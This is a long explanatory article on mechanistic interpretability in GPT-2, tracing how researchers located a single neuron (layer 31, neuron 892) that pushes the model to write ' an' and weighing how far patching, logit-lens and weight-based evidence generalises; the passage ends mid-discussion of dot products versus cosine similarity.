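# Finding single neurons that control a word choice in GPT-2, and how far the findings generalise

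## What a neuron is in GPT-2 and what it means for one to control a word

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. It writes longer passages by picking one piece, appending it and repeating the process. Because its weights are public and it is small by today's standards, it is often used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations a trained network performs. One question in that field is whether a single neuron, the smallest computing unit of such a network, can control a word choice. In 2023, two researchers found a neuron in GPT-2 Large that is largely responsible for the model writing "an" instead of "a" on a test prompt.

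English speakers choose between "a" and "an" by the sound of the next word, as in "an apple", "a lemon", "an hour" and "a university". GPT-2 writes from left to right, one piece of text at a time, so it has to choose the article before it produces that word. After "The animal with the long trunk is", for example, it has to produce "an" before "elephant". GPT-2 is trained only to give good probabilities for the next piece of text, but the probability of "an" is the chance that an indefinite article comes next and that a vowel sound follows it. To predict "an" well, the model therefore needs information about the word likely to follow.

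### From text to a score for each token

The pieces of text are tokens. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues built a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens by starting from single bytes and merging sequences that occur often. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. The merging rules kept letters apart from punctuation but let a space merge with the letters after it, so the article is the token " an", with its leading space, and "an" and " An" are separate tokens. The token " an" can also be the first piece of a rare word that starts with the same letters.

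For each token in the text, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which has 1,280 entries in GPT-2 Large. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, plus a vector for its position. Each layer then reads from the stream and adds to it in two steps. First, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones; for example, a head can carry information about "trunk" to the position of "is". Then the feed-forward layer, or MLP, works on each position separately, so a neuron in it can respond to "trunk" at the position of "is" only if attention has already brought that information there.

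After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position and takes its dot product with each token's unembedding vector. Each dot product is that token's logit, a raw score. The model converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Most experiments on "a" and "an" track the logit difference, which is the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a". Both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels, so the difference equals the logarithm of their ratio. At 0 the two articles are equally likely, and at 1 " an" is about 2.7 times as likely as " a". The difference also corresponds to a single direction in the residual stream, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out, which makes it easy to trace back through the model. It does not show whether either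 article is likely, since probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 give the same difference as 0.0006 and 0.0003. It also does not show whether a rise came from a higher logit for " an" or a lower one for " a".

### What one neuron adds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write out the arithmetic of a neuron. In slightly simplified notation it has two steps:

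activation = GELU(w_in · x + b)

contribution to the residual stream = activation × w_out

Here x is the normalised residual stream at one position, w_in is the neuron's list of input weights, b is a constant, and w_out is its output vector. GELU(z) is z multiplied by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For large positive z it returns nearly z, and for large negative z nearly zero. In between it dips to about −0.17, so a neuron that is "off" can still add a faint reversed copy of its output vector. (Many newer models use gated neurons, which have a second set of input weights.)

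The contribution reaches the logits through the final normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned gain to each entry. Let d be the unembedding vector of " an" minus that of " a", with the gains multiplied in, and let w_out have its mean subtracted. The neuron's direct effect on the logit difference is then

activation × (w_out · d) / σ

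For example, if the activation were 4, the dot product 6 and σ 12, the effect would be 2, which would multiply the odds of " an" against " a" by about 7.4. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes the general technique, direct logit attribution, which works because the final vector is a sum of what every component has added. The split between components is exact only while σ stays fixed, and σ depends on the whole sum. The technique also leaves out indirect effects. Later layers take the neuron's output as input and may amplify or cancel it, and measuring that requires running the model.

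Only a neuron's activation changes from one text to the next, so a neuron alone can only scale the fixed pattern in its output vector up or down. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) examined how the smallest GPT-2 predicts the closing year of a span of years, which has to be later than the opening one. Individual neurons favoured some years and disfavoured others, but because of this limit, none of the 3,072 in the layer under study computed "greater than". Choosing between two articles is much simpler. A single neuron could settle the choice by pushing the prediction in one direction, provided that it fires at the right moments, which depends on its input weights and on everything earlier in the model.

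### How many neurons there are to choose from

GPT-2 comes in four sizes. The layer counts and widths below are from Radford and colleagues. The parameter counts are those OpenAI gave when it released the models; their paper prints slightly lower ones, which are still quoted. The number of neurons per layer follows from a default in Hugging Face's widely used implementation, *Source code for transformers.configuration_gpt2*, which makes the feed-forward layer four times as wide as the residual stream.

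| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width of residual stream | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 184,320 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 million | 48 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 307,200 |

GPT-2 Large has 184,320 neurons, each with 1,280 input weights, a constant and 1,280 output weights. Together these come to about 472 million numbers, roughly three fifths of the model's parameters. Each neuron has a separate activation at every position in the text.

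A search on this scale will always rank some neuron first. If a test wrongly flagged one neuron in a thousand, it would flag about 184 in GPT-2 Large by chance alone. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that, in interpretability generally, testing many hypotheses on high-dimensional data can validate structure that is no better than a random baseline. The top-ranked neuron therefore needs further tests on material not used in the search.

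### Neurons as memories

Researchers were interpreting single neurons well before GPT-2. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes work from 2015 and 2016 on recurrent networks, an older design. Researchers inspected neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. That work concerned what makes a neuron fire. The idea that a transformer's neuron also promotes particular words came a few years later.

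Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed treating each neuron as a small memory. Its input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector is a value that favours certain next words. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and asked graduate students to inspect the 25 passages that activated each neuron most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average, an early hint that a neuron often has more than one trigger. In the lower layers, a neuron's favourite word almost never matched the word that followed its strongest trigger. In the upper layers, the two matched for up to 3.5 per cent of neurons, which is low but far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance.

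In the same paper, Geva and colleagues found that in every layer, for at least 68 per cent of the texts, the layer's top prediction did not match that of any single neuron in it. The predictions came from hundreds of active neurons together. Of the exceptions, 60 per cent involved very common words such as "the" and "of", and the researchers suggest that single neurons may store ready-made answers for very common patterns. If so, a common word like "an" is close to the best case for finding a one-neuron effect, and a poor guide to rarer words.

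Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, extended the idea to GPT-2. They treated a neuron's effect on a token as its activation, which varies with the text, multiplied by a fixed score, the dot product of the neuron's output vector and the token's embedding. Annotators linked 37 per cent of the top-scoring tokens of 120 neurons in GPT-2 Small to a recognisable concept, against 16 per cent for random vectors. One neuron promoted "which", "whose" and "whom"; another promoted coffee, tea and burgers. Holding ten hand-picked neurons at a high activation cut the share of toxic completions from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent on prompts chosen to provoke them, but made the model somewhat worse at predicting text.

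In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues applied the memory idea to facts. They used BERT, a model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. For each neuron, they raised the activation from zero to its normal value in twenty steps and added up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded at each step. They gave the name "knowledge neurons" to those that scored high across differently worded prompts for the same fact. They report about four per fact, but they had adjusted the cut-off until the average fell between two and five, so the figure does not measure how many neurons a fact needs. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) examined whether such neurons hold knowledge at all.

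### Four things "control" can mean

Saying that a neuron controls a word can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

The least demanding claim is that the model tends to predict " an" when the neuron's activation is high. One can test this by running the model over a large body of ordinary text and recording the neuron's activation and the model's predictions. In a similar test, Dai and colleagues found that their knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on web texts that mentioned both halves of a fact, and 0.019 on texts that mentioned only its subject. Such a correlation does not show that the neuron causes the prediction, because an earlier layer might affect the neuron and the logit separately. Joshi and colleagues place this kind of evidence on the lowest rung of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, one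 rung below interventions.

Sufficiency means that raising the neuron's activation is enough to produce the word. One can test this by forcing the activation up or by activation patching. Patching uses a clean prompt that leads to " an" and a nearly identical corrupted prompt that leads to " a". The model is run on the corrupted prompt with the neuron's activation copied in from the clean run. If " an" returns, the neuron was sufficient for that pair, though other components may also have been needed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". Patching the neuron restores the answer even though the circuit cannot work without the head, because the copied activation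 already includes the effect of the head's output.

Sufficiency also depends on the context. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) describe an image generator in which switching on "door" units adds doors where they make sense, but not in the sky. Similarly, a neuron might change " a" to " an" where an article is expected but have no effect elsewhere. An intervention can also work through a mechanism that the unmodified model never uses, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) illustrates with a constructed counterexample.

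Removing a neuron instead tests whether it is necessary. Ablation replaces its activation with zero or with its average, while patching in the reverse direction puts the corrupted value into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. If either of two neurons can supply " an", each is sufficient, and removing just one changes nothing. If the word takes both, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. The result also depends on the size of the lead. If " an" is ahead by 3 logits and the neuron supplies 2 of them, the model still ranks " an" first without it. Dai and colleagues found real but partial effects when they changed a fact's knowledge neurons. Setting the activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 per cent.

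The strongest claim is that the neuron does all this for only one word and on every prompt. No single intervention can establish it. Showing that the neuron controls only one word requires checking which other tokens its output vector promotes and which other predictions change when its activation changes. Showing that it does so on every prompt requires texts in which the neuron fires but another word follows, texts in which " an" appears while the neuron is inactive, and new prompts for the interventions, since a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts used to obtain it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, sets a similar standard for whole circuits: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to held-out examples.

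## Locating the neuron: from a pair of prompts to layer 31, neuron 892

Joseph Miller and Clement Neo found the neuron in January 2023, during a 48-hour hackathon on mechanistic interpretability that the AI safety group Apart Research organised. They started from a behaviour, the choice between " a" and " an", rather than from a particular neuron. Their post *We found an neuron in GPT-2* (2023) describes how they narrowed the search from the whole model to one layer, then to one neuron within it.

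### Finding a pair of prompts

Miller and Neo first needed a prompt that would make the model predict " an". They couldn't find one for which GPT-2 Small ranked " an" first, so they moved to GPT-2 Large. They later saw on a large body of text that even the larger model predicts " an" too rarely. They suggest that smaller models fall back on " a" because it is the more common article.

The prompt that finally worked was "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...". It stops where the article should come, and GPT-2 Large gave " an" a probability of 64 per cent as the next token.

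The first sentence is there to make an article likely. It gives the model an example in which "picked" is followed by an article and then the tree's fruit. Without this sentence, the model gave other continuations, such as "up", a higher probability. The example also works slightly against " an", because a model that merely copied its article would write " a".

For the corrupted prompt, Miller and Neo changed "apple" to "lemon", and the model then preferred " a". The two prompts differ by one word at one position, so every difference between the two runs comes from that word. The design comes from research on indirect object identification (IOI), and the original hackathon entry, *We Discovered An Neuron*, describes the prompt as "IOI-inspired". In the IOI task, a sentence names John and Mary, John then gives something away, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. Researchers swap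 the names to find out which parts of the model pick the right name.

A pair like this can only reveal components that behave differently on the two prompts. Both prompts call for an indefinite article followed by a fruit, so a component that detects "an article comes next" does the same thing in both runs, and patching it changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a prompt about Angela Merkel's country and another about Joe Biden's. Patching between them finds the components that distinguish the two politicians but misses those that identify the answer as a country. Apples and lemons also differ in more than their first sound, so a component that responded to apples in particular, and happened to favour " an", would show up as clearly as one that responded to vowels.

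### Reading the prediction after each layer

Miller and Neo began with the logit lens, a technique that the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model, which gives the logits the model would output if it stopped there. One run of the model is enough to do this for every layer.

On the apple prompt, the logit difference favoured " a" through roughly the first 30 layers, then jumped towards " an" after the MLP of layer 31 (the model's 36 layers are numbered 0 to 35). A reader of the post estimated from the chart that the jump was about 1.5 logits, which would multiply the odds of " an" against " a" by about 4.5. Miller and Neo guess that the earlier layers predict an indefinite article, and that " a" is the more likely one until the model has taken the fruit into account.

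The logit lens only reads the model's state, so it can show that the prediction changed at layer 31 but not what would have happened if layer 31 had behaved differently. It also misses indirect effects. A component at the position of "apple" adds nothing directly to the stream at the position of "picked", so the lens does not detect its contribution even if the whole prediction depends on it.

### Patching layers, then neurons

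Activation patching fills that gap. Miller and Neo ran the lemon prompt again and again, each time replacing the output of one component with its value from the apple run and letting all later layers compute as usual. They measured each patch by its relative recovery:

relative recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

LD is the logit difference. A value of 1 means the patch restored the apple prompt's full logit difference, and 0 means it changed nothing. A negative value means it pushed the model further towards " a".

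A recovery of 50 per cent can leave the patched model preferring either article, depending on how far each prompt was from a tie. Suppose the difference is 1 on the apple prompt and −3 on the lemon prompt. A patch that raises the lemon prompt's difference to −1 recovers (−1 + 3) / (1 + 3), or 50 per cent, and the model still prefers " a". If the differences are instead 3 and −1, a patch that raises the lemon prompt's difference to 1 also recovers 50 per cent, but the model now prefers " an".

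Three components stood out in the sweep over layers: the attention in layer 26 and the MLPs in layers 0 and 31. Miller and Neo take layer 26 to be where information about "apple" reaches the position of "picked".

Layer 0 is probably a false lead. Neel Nanda, who judged the hackathon, tentatively suggests that the first MLP in GPT-2 acts as an extension of the embedding, and that later layers read a word's identity from its output. Restoring that output would then amount to putting "apple" back into the prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) also sets aside the first few layers of GPT-2 XL, because the first MLP has a large influence whatever the task.

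That left layer 31, whose MLP has 5,120 neurons. Miller and Neo patched them one at a time. They could do so because an MLP has only one hidden layer, so its neurons all take the same normalised residual stream as input and none feeds into another. The model adds their contributions together. Overwriting one activation therefore leaves the other 5,119 unchanged. The attention heads of a single layer are independent in the same way, and researchers were already patching those individually. Patching individual neurons was new enough to surprise Nanda, who wrote in the judges' feedback on *We Discovered An Neuron* that he had not seen anyone seriously try it and had not been sure it would work.

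Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50 per cent of the logit difference, while patching the entire layer 31 MLP, which includes that neuron, recovered 49 per cent.

### What the two figures imply about the other neurons

If the neurons' effects simply added up, the other 5,119 would together contribute minus one percentage point. Miller and Neo conclude that the rest of the layer is "entirely unhelpful", which is right for the total on this pair of prompts. But individual neurons could still have effects that cancel out. For example, twenty could push towards " an" by two points each while twenty others push back by slightly more, for the same total.

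The test would also miss some neurons that strongly influence the article. If a neuron fires equally on both prompts, patching its activation changes nothing, so its recovery is zero. Layer 31 could therefore contain undetected neurons that steadily promote " a" whenever an article is due.

Recoveries along a chain of components count the same information several times, so neuron 892's 50 per cent does not mean that the rest of the model contributes the other half. Replacing "lemon" with "apple" in the input recovers 100 per cent by definition, and part of that recovery flows through neuron 892. The recovery measured for the attention that brings the fruit to the final position also includes this effect. The recoveries of all components can add up to far more than 100 per cent, or to less if some of them only work in combination.

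Patching one component at a time misses cases where two components have to act together, since restoring either one leaves the other corrupted. According to *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, an unchanged output means that the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere. This is a reasonable first reading, but it is wrong in those cases.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, worked out how much single patches can miss. Take two neurons whose activations change by Δa and Δb between the prompts, and suppose that their joint effect on the logit difference is

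p·Δa + q·Δb + r·Δa·Δb

Patching the first neuron alone reveals the first term, and patching the second alone reveals the second. Revealing r requires patching both together, because a single patch leaves one of the two changes at zero. Neurons in the same MLP fit this case exactly, since changing one doesn't change the others. Kadu and colleagues also count the degrees of freedom that single patches leave undetermined when formulas up to the third degree are allowed and one component's output is a linear function of another's. The count is 3 of 10 with two components and 40 of 56 with five.

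In 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 Small and two newer models, Kadu and colleagues found that the interaction they predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both components at once. But when they directly measured an interaction between two groups of attention heads in the IOI circuit, it was small. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by 2.62 per cent of its typical size. They regard that result as exploratory.

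Zhang and Nanda found larger departures from simple addition in GPT-2 XL. When they patched three, five or ten neighbouring MLPs at once on factual prompts, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects.

Patching the whole of layer 31 restores all 5,120 neurons together, including their interactions. The result was within about a point of patching neuron 892 alone. This rules out a large net contribution from combinations of neurons within the layer on this pair of prompts, though large opposing effects could still cancel out.

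Miller and Neo report patching individual neurons only in layer 31, which they chose because the layer as a whole scored well. This leaves open the effects of single neurons in other layers and of combinations across layers. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting coarse and then refining, which saves many runs, but this approach can miss a strong neuron if others in its layer cancel its effect. The search therefore shows that neuron 892 ranks first within layer 31 on this pair, but not that it ranks first among the model's 184,320 neurons.

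### Why the logit lens and patching disagree

Layer 31 seems to account for nearly all of the effect on the logit lens chart, but about half in the patching results. Miller and Neo were not certain why, but did not find the gap surprising. They suggest that a later MLP, perhaps layer 33's, adds a good deal to the logit of " a" on the lemon prompt, and that patching layer 31 hardly changes this contribution.

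The two techniques also measure different things, so they need not agree. The lens follows a single prompt from layer to layer, while patching compares two prompts and holds everything except the patched component at its lemon value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the MLP of layer 31 adds 1.5 to the logit difference on the apple prompt and subtracts 0.5 on the lemon prompt. Patching in its apple output then raises the difference by 2 logits. If the two prompts end up 4 logits apart, that is a recovery of 50 per cent, even if the lens chart shows a large jump at that layer. The remaining 2 logits have to come from other components whose outputs differ between the prompts, such as attention heads that write directly to the output, or MLPs in layers 32 to 35 that still read a mostly "lemon" stream.

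Patching a component can also change what later layers compute. The lens captures only the component's direct effect, while patching includes these later changes and so measures what Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, call the total effect. The total effect is smaller than the direct effect when later layers compensate for the change, and it is the relevant measure of whether one neuron can change what the model writes.

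### How to corrupt the prompt

Miller and Neo replaced one word with another of the same kind, a method called symmetric token replacement. The main alternative in 2023 was to add random noise to the embedding of the key word, which avoids having to find a good substitute. When Zhang and Nanda compared the two on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which earlier work had taken as the place where the model recalls facts. The peak was barely noticeable with word replacement. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

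Noise seems to damage the mechanism under study as well as remove the information. Zhang and Nanda found that, on normal prompts in the IOI task, the attention heads that copy the right name gave it 58 per cent of their attention. When the names were swapped, the heads behaved the same way with the roles reversed, but with noise they split their attention, giving 26 per cent to one name and 21 per cent to the other. Restoring the heads that steer them brought back the full logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Word replacement is therefore the better choice wherever a suitable word exists, as many do for "a" and "an".

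The choice of which word to replace also affects what patching finds. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the giver in IOI sentences, patching found one of the three main name-copying heads. When they changed the first mention and the recipient instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. Miller and Neo's apple-and-lemon pair changes the tree in the second sentence and holds the example in the first constant. Changing the fruit in the first sentence, so that the example contains "an orange" instead of "a pear", would trace how the example influences the article.

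Miller and Neo copied clean values into the corrupted run, which tests whether a neuron is sufficient. Copying corrupted values into the clean run tests whether it is necessary, and would also reveal neurons that only work in combination, though not neurons that can substitute for each other. Patching a layer takes only 5,120 short runs, so there is little reason not to do both.

### Which metric to use

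The logit difference suits this task because the question is about two words. A component that makes any article more likely raises both logits, so its effect cancels in the difference. If Miller and Neo had tracked the probability of " an" instead, that component would have looked important, although it doesn't affect which article the model chooses.

Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also miss attention heads that work against the right answer, as Zhang and Nanda show on the IOI task. After corruption, the right name had an average probability of 3 per cent, so no patch could lower it by more than three points. Their threshold for calling a head important was a drop of 2.7 points. One known negative head caused a drop of only 2.2 points, so it was missed, although it was detectable using the logit difference. A search using probability could miss a neuron that suppresses " an"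 for the same reason, since " an" may already have little probability on the lemon prompt.

The logit difference requires a specific wrong answer to compare with, but many prompts have several plausible continuations. Partly for this reason, Kramár and colleagues use the negative log probability of the right token instead. The logit difference also doesn't show whether a neuron raised " an" or lowered " a". Miller and Neo settled that question for neuron 892 by examining its output weights.

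### One pair of prompts or many

So far, Miller and Neo's search has relied on only one pair of prompts. One pair is not enough to distinguish a neuron for " an" from a neuron for apples, or from one that responds to fruit trees in the second of two parallel sentences.

Kramár and colleagues built a larger test for the same choice. Each prompt starts with an example of each article, in which someone wants one pear and asks for "a pear", then wants one orange and asks for "an orange". The prompt then introduces a third object in the same way and stops before the article. They used ten objects that take "a", such as boat, drum and wall, and ten that take "an", such as axe, egg and umbrella, and combined them into 100 pairs. Like Miller and Neo, they found that smaller models do badly without an example in the prompt. Adding one example for each article improved results drastically, although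 the order of the examples also affected results, in no consistent direction.

Kramár and colleagues ran this test on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The test compared search methods, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the finding about GPT-2. They point out that some components have a real effect on only one prompt, for instance because they respond to a particular object, and they saw a few such cases with names in the IOI task. Averaging over 100 pairs moves these components down the ranking, but with only one pair, a neuron that responds specifically to apples could rank first.

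Averaging can also hide a neuron with a strong influence. If the neuron favours " an" on some pairs and " a" on others, the effects cancel and its average ends up near zero. Kramár and colleagues found enough cancellation in the IOI task that they averaged the absolute values of the estimated effects. But the claim that a neuron promotes " an" depends on the sign, so it makes sense to report the recovery for each pair along with the average.

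For a first search, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a narrow set of prompts that vary one thing, since this makes it easier to tell what a component responds to. To confirm a finding, they recommend a wide set that varies everything in the hypothesis. By that standard, one pair of prompts was a reasonable way for Miller and Neo to find a candidate neuron, but not enough to confirm the finding.

### Exact patching or gradient estimates

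Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component it tests. Testing one layer of GPT-2 Large at the final position of a prompt of about twenty tokens takes 5,120 runs, which is manageable in a weekend. Testing all 184,320 neurons at that position takes 36 times as many, and testing them at every position takes several million. The number of runs becomes impractical for larger models. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

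Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. For a patch from the apple run into the lemon run, the estimated effect of a neuron is

(activation on apple prompt − activation on lemon prompt) × gradient

where the gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the neuron's activation changes in the lemon run. If the activation differs by 5 and the gradient is 0.4, to take invented numbers, the estimated effect is 2 logits. Two forward runs and one backward run supply the estimates for every neuron in the model at once.

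The estimate treats the rest of the model as a straight line, and it goes wrong where the model is far from straight. Kramár and colleagues identify two main causes of components that the method overlooks:

- Attention can be saturated. If a head already gives almost all its attention to one token, small changes have no effect and the gradient is close to zero, even though a large change would redirect the head.
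- Direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. If a neuron promotes a word and later layers push back almost as hard, a small error in estimating the pushback can wipe out what is left. In one neuron that the method had missed, the direct effect was 12.2 times the total effect.

Their improved version recomputes the attention exactly and repeats the backward run, switching off one layer's contribution each time to prevent the cancellation. The repeated runs make it slower, and they help less when averaging over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to occur on particular pairs. For neurons, Kramár and colleagues recommend the improved version for a single pair and the plain one for a larger set.

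In either case they use the estimates only to draw up a shortlist, then patch each candidate to measure its effect exactly. This removes neurons that the estimate overrated but doesn't recover those it missed, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on how large an overlooked effect could be.

Exact patching was feasible for layer 31 alone, so it was the better choice there. Estimates would have been useful for the neurons that Miller and Neo did not patch one by one. They could have ranked all 184,320 neurons with three runs, then patched the top few hundred exactly to find out whether any neuron outside layer 31 has a comparable effect to neuron 892.

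### Whether the choice of task was convenient

A commenter on the post had a different worry. The choice between " a" and " an" seemed very convenient to study, and the commenter suspected that it could have come from p-hacking, which here would mean trying many similar tasks and reporting the one that gave a neat result. The commenter asked why the study hadn't used "this" and "that", or any other pair of simple words. In the judges' feedback, Nanda had also been surprised at how cleanly the project had worked out, and wondered how many things the two had tried.

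Miller and Neo replied that they had little reason for choosing this task. It was the first thing they investigated, they were excited to find a single neuron behind it, and they kept going, with 48 hours for the whole project. If so, they did not choose it after failing to find such a neuron for other tasks. They did search through prompts and two sizes of model, but they selected for a behaviour (the model writing " an") before they knew anything about its neurons. That is much less of a problem than selecting a prompt because one neuron dominates on it. It may still have biased the result, since a prompt on which the model is unusually confident of " an" could also be one on which the neuron is unusually active.

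Picking the best of 5,120 neurons is also a form of selection, and the result could be peculiar to this pair of prompts. It isn't due to measurement noise, because the model has none, and patching neuron 892 on this pair will recover 50 per cent every time. The neuron also didn't narrowly beat many similar ones, since an even split of the layer's 49 per cent would have given each neuron only about a hundredth of a percentage point. The authors agreed in their reply that patching shows how much the neuron matters on this particular prompt, so they also examined its output weights and its activity on a large and varied body of text.

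## Reading from its weights which words a neuron promotes

Patching showed that neuron 892 moves the model towards " an" on the apple-and-lemon pair, but not how. The neuron could raise the logit of " an", lower the logit of " a", or write something unrelated to either article that a neuron in a later layer turns into a higher logit for " an". A neuron's output vector is the same for every text, so its weights can help distinguish these cases without running the model again.

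### From congruence to a change in a logit

In *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo call the dot product of a neuron's output vector with a token's embedding the neuron's congruence with that token. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens at the start and to score them at the end, so a token's embedding is also its unembedding vector. A neuron's direct effect on one logit is therefore

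change in logit = activation × congruence / σ

where σ is again the standard deviation in the final normalisation. Strictly, the token's vector should include the normalisation's gains, which can change which tokens score highest.

As a small example, take an invented model whose residual stream has four entries:

- The neuron's output vector is (3, 1, −2, −2).
- The vector for " an" is (2, 1, −1, 0), which gives a congruence of 6 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 9.
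- The vector for " a" is (1, 0, −1, 1), which gives a congruence of 3 + 0 + 2 − 2 = 3.

With an activation of 2 and a σ of 6, the neuron adds 3 to the logit of " an" and 1 to the logit of " a". Suppose that without the neuron " an" had a probability of 5 per cent and " a" 20 per cent, and that the neuron does not change the other logits. The probability of " an" then rises to 44 per cent and that of " a" to 24 per cent, while all the other tokens become less likely. With an activation of 0.2, the neuron would raise the probability of " an" only to 6.5 per cent.

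A neuron's high congruence with one token means little if its congruence with every other token is about as high, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the example, the congruence of 9 with " an" would be unremarkable if the average were 8. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) therefore subtracts the average token's vector from each token's vector before taking the dot product.

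### What neuron 892 promotes

Miller and Neo calculated neuron 892's congruence with every token in the vocabulary. It was far higher for " an" than for ordinary words such as " any" and " had". Only " an", " An", "An" and "an" stood out from the rest, with "an" well below the other three. They also calculated the congruence of every neuron in the model with " an". Neuron 892 scored highest, though a few others scored fairly high.

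*We Discovered An Neuron* concludes that the neuron basically adds the embedding of " an" to the residual stream. A direct push towards " an" is therefore the simplest explanation of the patching result, but the neuron may also act indirectly, since four more layers read the stream after layer 31. In the judges' feedback on the paper, Neel Nanda asked how much of the neuron's effect was direct and how much went through later layers. He also suggested looking at the tokens it suppresses as well as those it promotes.

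One commenter found it curious that the neuron promotes all the spellings together, since they play different roles in text. Another suggested that the spellings may have similar embeddings. If two tokens have nearly the same vector, any output vector has nearly the same dot product with both, so the overlap need not reflect anything about the neuron's function. Promoting all the spellings also does little harm in the middle of a sentence. If " An" starts with a probability of one in a million, adding 3 to its logit raises that probability to at most about 20 in a million.

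### Two searches for other such neurons

The result suggested a way to find neurons for other words without choosing a prompt first. In GPT-2 Large, it takes about 9.3 billion dot products to compare all 184,320 neurons with all 50,257 tokens, but this is a single matrix multiplication and needs no text. Miller and Neo first looked for tokens that have one outstanding neuron:

1. For each token, find the neuron with the highest congruence.
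2. Subtract the congruence of the second-best neuron for the same token.
3. Rank the token-neuron pairs by this gap.

They expected the model to rely on such a neuron whenever it predicted the token. The search led them to layer 28 neuron 1921 and the token " though". But when they ran the model on a large body of text, the neuron's activation predicted " though" much less reliably than neuron 892's predicted " an". The passages that activated the neuron most showed that it also promotes " however". Their test counted a failure whenever the neuron fired and " however" was the model's top prediction. The neuron's congruence with the whole vocabulary showed the same two tokens as outliers, so the weights alone could have revealed this. The search missed it because it only compared different neurons' congruence with the same token, not one neuron's congruence with different tokens.

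Their second search makes both comparisons:

1. Match every token with the neuron that has the highest congruence with it.
2. Match every neuron with its highest-scoring token in the same way.
3. Keep only the pairs in which each is the other's best match.
4. For each remaining pair, calculate the neuron's lead over the second-best neuron for that token, and the token's lead over the second-best token for that neuron.
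5. Multiply the two leads and rank the pairs by the product.

These invented congruences show how the searches differ:

| Token | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| " though" | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| " however" | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| "i" | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The pair " though" and neuron A ranks first in the first search, with a gap of 12 − 3 = 9, ahead of "i" and neuron C, with a gap of 8. The second search multiplies the lead among neurons by the lead among words. Neuron A leads the other neurons by 9, but " though" leads " however" by only 1, so the product is 9. The pair "i" and neuron C ranks first in this search because its leads are 8 and 7, which gives a product of 56.

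In GPT-2 Large, the second search ranked layer 33 neuron 4142 and the token "i" first. The neuron's top-activating texts confirmed the match, and in all of the top five pairs, the neuron's activation correlated strongly with the prediction of its token. One of the five pairs included "an" without a leading space, which GPT-2 mostly uses inside words. The best match for this token is layer 34 neuron 4549, not neuron 892. The scoring puts neuron 892 at a disadvantage because "An" and " An" reduce the lead of " an".

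Five good pairs from the top of a ranking show that the search can find such neurons, but not how often a high score further down would be misleading. Miller and Neo write that they "don't know" whether congruence measures how far a neuron predicts a token.

### Dot product or cosine similarity

A commenter asked why they had used the dot product instead of cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors and so measures only direction. The commenter objected that the length of an output vector can be arbitrary, because a model could shrink a neuron's output weights and enlarge its input weights to compensate.

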